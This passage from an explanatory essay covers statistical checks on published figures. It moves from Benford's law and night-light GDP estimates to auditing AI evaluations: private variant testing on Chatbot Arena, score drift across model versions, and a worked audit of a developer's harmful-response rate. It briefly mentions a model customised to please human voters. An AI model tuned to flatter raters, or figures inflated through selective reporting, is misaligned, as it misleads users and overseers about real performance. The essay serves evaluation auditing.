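This gives 30.1% for a leading 1 and 4.6% for a leading 9. A sum that grows at a constant percentage rate, for example, spends much longer with a leading 1 because it has to double to get from 1 million to 2 million, but needs to grow by only 11% to get from 9 million to 10 million. People who invent numbers tend to use the leading digits too evenly.

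Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues (2011), in *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data*, applied Benford's law to figures that EU countries had sent to Eurostat for calculating their deficits. The data covered eleven years, with about 130 values per country each year, according to *Statistics could have detected manipulated Greek finances* (Muller, 2011). Among the euro countries, Greece's figures deviated most from the expected pattern.

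That result is less impressive than it looks, because the study came out after Greece's misreporting was public knowledge. Harford reports in *Look out for No. 1* (2011) that Romania, Latvia and Belgium also had odd digits. An auditor with only this test would have had several suspects and no way to choose between them. The test can also miss fraud. Harford points out that the investment returns Bernard Madoff invented for his clients pass it. Leaving a hospital bill out of the accounts also produces no odd digits, and omissions like this made up much of Greece's understatement.

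Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues (2014), in *Deficit versus social statistics*, tried to strengthen the method by comparing deficit data with social security statistics, which governments have less reason to falsify because the EU doesn't use them to police deficits. In 26 of 27 countries, the social security statistics fitted Benford's law better than the deficit data did. They concluded that governments widely misreport their deficits. But a result this uniform could also mean that even honest deficit data fit the law less well than social security data.

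Benford's law is of little use for AI scores, which are mostly percentages in a narrow range, but a simpler arithmetic check works. If a developer marks 200 responses as harmful or harmless, the failure rate must be a multiple of 0.5%. A reported 2.3% means the developer excluded some responses, weighted them or ran prompts several times, and the developer should state which in the metric's definition.

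### Economic growth from space

Richer places usually give off more light at night, and a government can't easily falsify satellite images. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used night-time light to test whether autocracies exaggerate their growth. His data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same title.

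The method compares how much GDP growth governments report for the same growth in light. Suppose 10% more light goes with 3% more reported GDP in democracies and 4% more in autocracies. If the two groups are otherwise alike, autocracies report a third more growth than they should. Martinez estimated the overstatement at about 35%, which would turn a true growth rate of 2% into a reported 2.7%.

The groups also differ in other ways. An autocracy may have more heavy industry, or may only just be bringing electricity to its villages. Martinez accounted for many such differences and still found the gap, which was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints. He explains in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* that autocracies did not inflate figures others could check, such as foreign trade.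 The excess was in public investment and government consumption. Differences in industry or lighting would not easily produce that pattern.

The 35% is an average over many countries and years, so nobody can use it to correct one country's growth rate for one year. It also depends on the assumption that democracies report honestly. The economist Chan used night lights to study democracies and found that they over-report growth too, and that governments gain support in the polls afterwards. If Chan is right, Martinez's figure measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies do.

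The same problem arises within a single country. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) estimated the relationship between light and GDP for China as a whole and applied it to local areas. From 2011 to 2019, local governments' figures were about 2.3 percentage points too high on average. If the national figure was also inflated, the true excess was larger. But the national relationship may not hold in every city, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

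### From an anomaly to a verdict

An anomaly shows that a published figure and an outside check disagree by more than chance would explain. To conclude that the figure is wrong, the outsider must also rule out a fault in the check and a difference in what the two measure. Cavallo came closest to doing this, because his method had worked in four other countries and he had tried the obvious alternatives. The digit test is the weakest of these methods and is best used to decide which accounts to examine first.

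None of the methods can show intent. The evidence of intent came from INDEC's own staff in Argentina and from the accounting office's records in Greece.

An outsider can run five similar checks on an AI metric.

| Check | What to do | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the old test | Give the new model the old items, with the old harness and scoring rule | The auditor's setup differs from the publisher's |
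| Find an independent measure | Compare the series with one the publisher can't influence | The two measure different things |
| Compare archived pages | Save every version of the results and the definition, and mark the differences | The publisher announced a correction elsewhere |
| Look for missing results | List the tests in earlier reports and see which ones have gone | The old test was faulty or too easy |
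| Look for jumps at method changes | Compare the jump with the usual movement between releases | A better model came out at the same time |

The first check is the best because it measures the missing number directly. For the second, an auditor should follow Cavallo's precaution and see whether the outside test agrees with the published scores of several other developers before using it to challenge one. Martinez's breakdown suggests another comparison, between tests that outsiders can run and tests that only the developer can. If harmful behaviour falls sharply on the in-house tests but hardly at all on the public ones, the in-house tests need a closer look. They may just be newer, or closer to what the developer trained the model to do.

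Sudden changes in a published series are easy to find but can easily be overinterpreted. Argentina's monthly inflation fell from 1.1% in January 2007 to 0.4% in February, the first month in which the index was manipulated. Inflation can move that much in a month for ordinary reasons, so the drop alone proved little, but it gave economists a date from which to start looking.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

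A 2025 dispute over the voting website Chatbot Arena centered on missing results. Companies could test unreleased models there under false names, and the site published scores only for the models they then released. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) set out to count the unpublished tests.

For "The Leaderboard Illusion", researchers collected about 5,800 Chatbot Arena match-ups from January to March 2025 and recorded what the anonymous models replied about their own identity. They traced 10 private variants to Google and 27 to Meta, which tested all 27 shortly before releasing Llama 4. They also used the leaderboard's public edit history and large sets of past votes, and found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, with no announcement. The official list of retired models had 47 names.

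A company that tests many variants and publishes the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. If $N$ equally good variants have scores that vary by chance with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest score will on average be too high by

$$c_N \times \sigma$$

where $c_N$ is about 0.56 for two variants and 2.0 for 27. Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a $\sigma$ of about 11 if they are the usual 95% intervals. The better of two copies would then be about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22.

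LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company would exploit noise by choosing the luckier result. LMArena's better argument was that the gain is small, only about 11 points by its calculation for 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and shrinks as new votes come in after release. Another 3,000 votes should roughly halve it.

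Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, and their text gives both 100 points from ten variants and 50 from 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, and that picking a variant that really is better is not an error. Both objections are right, so the simulation is weak evidence of how far the real scores were off.

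The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and thought only some companies knew the option existed. The operators replied that their policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to everyone. They had tested nine unreleased models in 2025 for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and employs several of the study's authors, an interest the study discloses.

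Choosing the best variant also misleads people if the public gets a different one. In April 2025, the operators said Meta should have made clearer that the Llama 4 model it tested had been customised to please human voters, according to a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025). The score was real, but most users would never run the model that earned it. Willison also thought the operators' first replies to the study missed its most interesting point. The unpublished scores would have helped outsiders judge how well each company was doing.

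The rules have since improved. By October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* promised a public list of retired models and a log of every change in method since July 2025. The operators had first offered to mark a score as provisional only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under the later policy, the score of any model tested anonymously is provisional until enough new votes have come in. A company that releases a model early on the site must also confirm in writing that the public will get the same model.

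The site has not adopted the study's first recommendation, which was to publish every score permanently. Companies can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they dislike. Readers can now be fairly confident that the winning score isn't mostly luck, but they still can't see how many variants lost.

### One test, twelve models

Sometimes a publisher keeps the same test but carries an old model's score over to a new model without rerunning the test. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how risky this is in three successive versions of each of four open model families, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. All twelve models received the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, and answered every question under three prompts.

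Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 points from one version to the next. By the study's estimate, chance alone would have produced changes of about 2.2 points. Nearly half of the changes were for the worse. Qwen's truthfulness score, for example, went from 42.5% to 51.3% and then to 24.7%, so quoting the second model's score for the third would have overstated it by about 27 points.

The study covers only fairly small models, with at most 12 billion parameters, and four of the five tests were not in their standard form. The 2.2 points are also only a rough measure, because the calculation did not account for all the models answering the same questions. Fan and colleagues could not correct this afterwards because they had saved only the totals, not the individual answers. They recommend publishing every score with the exact model version and the test date, which would take a developer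 almost no effort.

### A worked audit

Suppose a developer reports that harmful responses fell from 4.0% for its old model to 2.0% for its new one, and mentions an "updated" test in a footnote. Both versions of the test have 1,000 prompts, and the auditor can get the old prompts, the old scoring rule and both models.

The auditor should first run the old test on the old model to check that it still gives about 4.0%. If it gives 5.5%, something in the auditor's setup is different, and any comparison would be misleading. Here it gives 4.0%, so the auditor runs the old test on the new model and gets 3.6%.

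| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4.0% | Not published |
| New model | 3.6% | 2.0% |

The reported fall of 2.0 points then splits in two, by the same subtraction that separated METR's new tasks from real progress:

$$2.0 - 4.0 = (3.6 - 4.0) + (2.0 - 3.6) = -0.4 - 1.6$$

The model accounts for 0.4 points and the change of test for 1.6, or 80% of the apparent improvement.

Even the 0.4 may be chance, since it means 36 harmful responses instead of 40. Treating the two runs as separate samples of 1,000, the standard error of the difference is

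$$\sqrt{\frac{0.040 \times 0.960}{1000} + \frac{0.036 \times 0.964}{1000}} \approx 0.0086$$

or 0.86 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 times that in each direction, so it runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 1.3. The new model could be somewhat safer, no different or somewhat worse.

The developer's own comparison would have passed this check, because the fall from 4.0% to 2.0% has a standard error of 0.76 points and is very unlikely to be chance. But a significance test can't show that the two figures measure the same thing.

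The auditor can get a more precise estimate from the individual responses, because both models answered the old prompts. Suppose 30 prompts produced harmful responses from both models, 10 only from the old one and 6 only from the new one. The 30 cancel out of the difference, so the standard error now depends on the other 16 and is about $\sqrt{16}/1000$, or 0.4 points. The interval narrows to between a fall of 1.2 points and a rise of 0.4, which still includes no change.

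With separate samples, the auditor would need about 36,000 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 4.0% to 3.6%. Few developers will pay for that, so an honest report often has to leave the question open. It could publish this sentence:

> On our old test, the new model gave harmful responses to 3.6% of prompts and its predecessor to 4.0%, a difference within sampling error. The new model gave harmful responses to 2.0% of prompts on our new test, but that figure can't be compared with the other two.

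The auditor should also run the new test on the old model. A result near 2.4% would confirm that the new test is easier. A result near 4.0% would mean that the new model did improve on the new prompts, and that the two tests measure different things. The developer would then have to explain which test better measures the harm it cares about.

### What outsiders need to see

This audit needed more access than most outsiders get.

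| Access | What it makes possible | What remains possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Old model versions | Reproducing the old figure, and running the new test on the old model | Running the old test on the new model |
| Private test items | Rerunning the test and checking its quality | Running the public items, or a similar test |
| Transcripts | Marking the same answers under both scoring rules, and comparing models prompt by prompt | Comparing totals, with wider margins of error |
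| Logs of every run | Finding discarded runs and unpublished variants | Asking for a signed count of the runs |

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep test items secret while letting others check them later. The question writers first publish fingerprints of the questions and answers. Every model then takes the test in the same sealed environment, which records and signs all inputs and outputs. Afterwards the organisers reveal a random sample of the questions so that others can check them against the fingerprints and look for leaks. The organisers then replace the revealed questions with new ones. The process takes a lot of work, and readers have to trust whoever runs the environment instead of the company whose model is being tested.

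A refusal should raise more suspicion when honest publishers would rarely refuse the same request, though it doesn't prove that a figure is false. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has inflated a trend, and that a developer who had done so would refuse access 90% of the time. If half of honest developers would also refuse, perhaps because the transcripts contain private conversations, a refusal raises the auditor's estimate only to about 17%. If just 5% of honest developers would refuse, it raises the estimate to about 67%.

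Auditors therefore learn most from requests that are easy and harmless to grant. A developer can reasonably decline to share an old model's weights or instructions for making a pathogen. It will find it much harder to justify withholding the number of prompts, the date of the scoring rule or the new model's total on the old test. If the developer refuses those too, the auditor can report the 2.0% as the developer's result on its new test and call the fall from 4.0% unverified.
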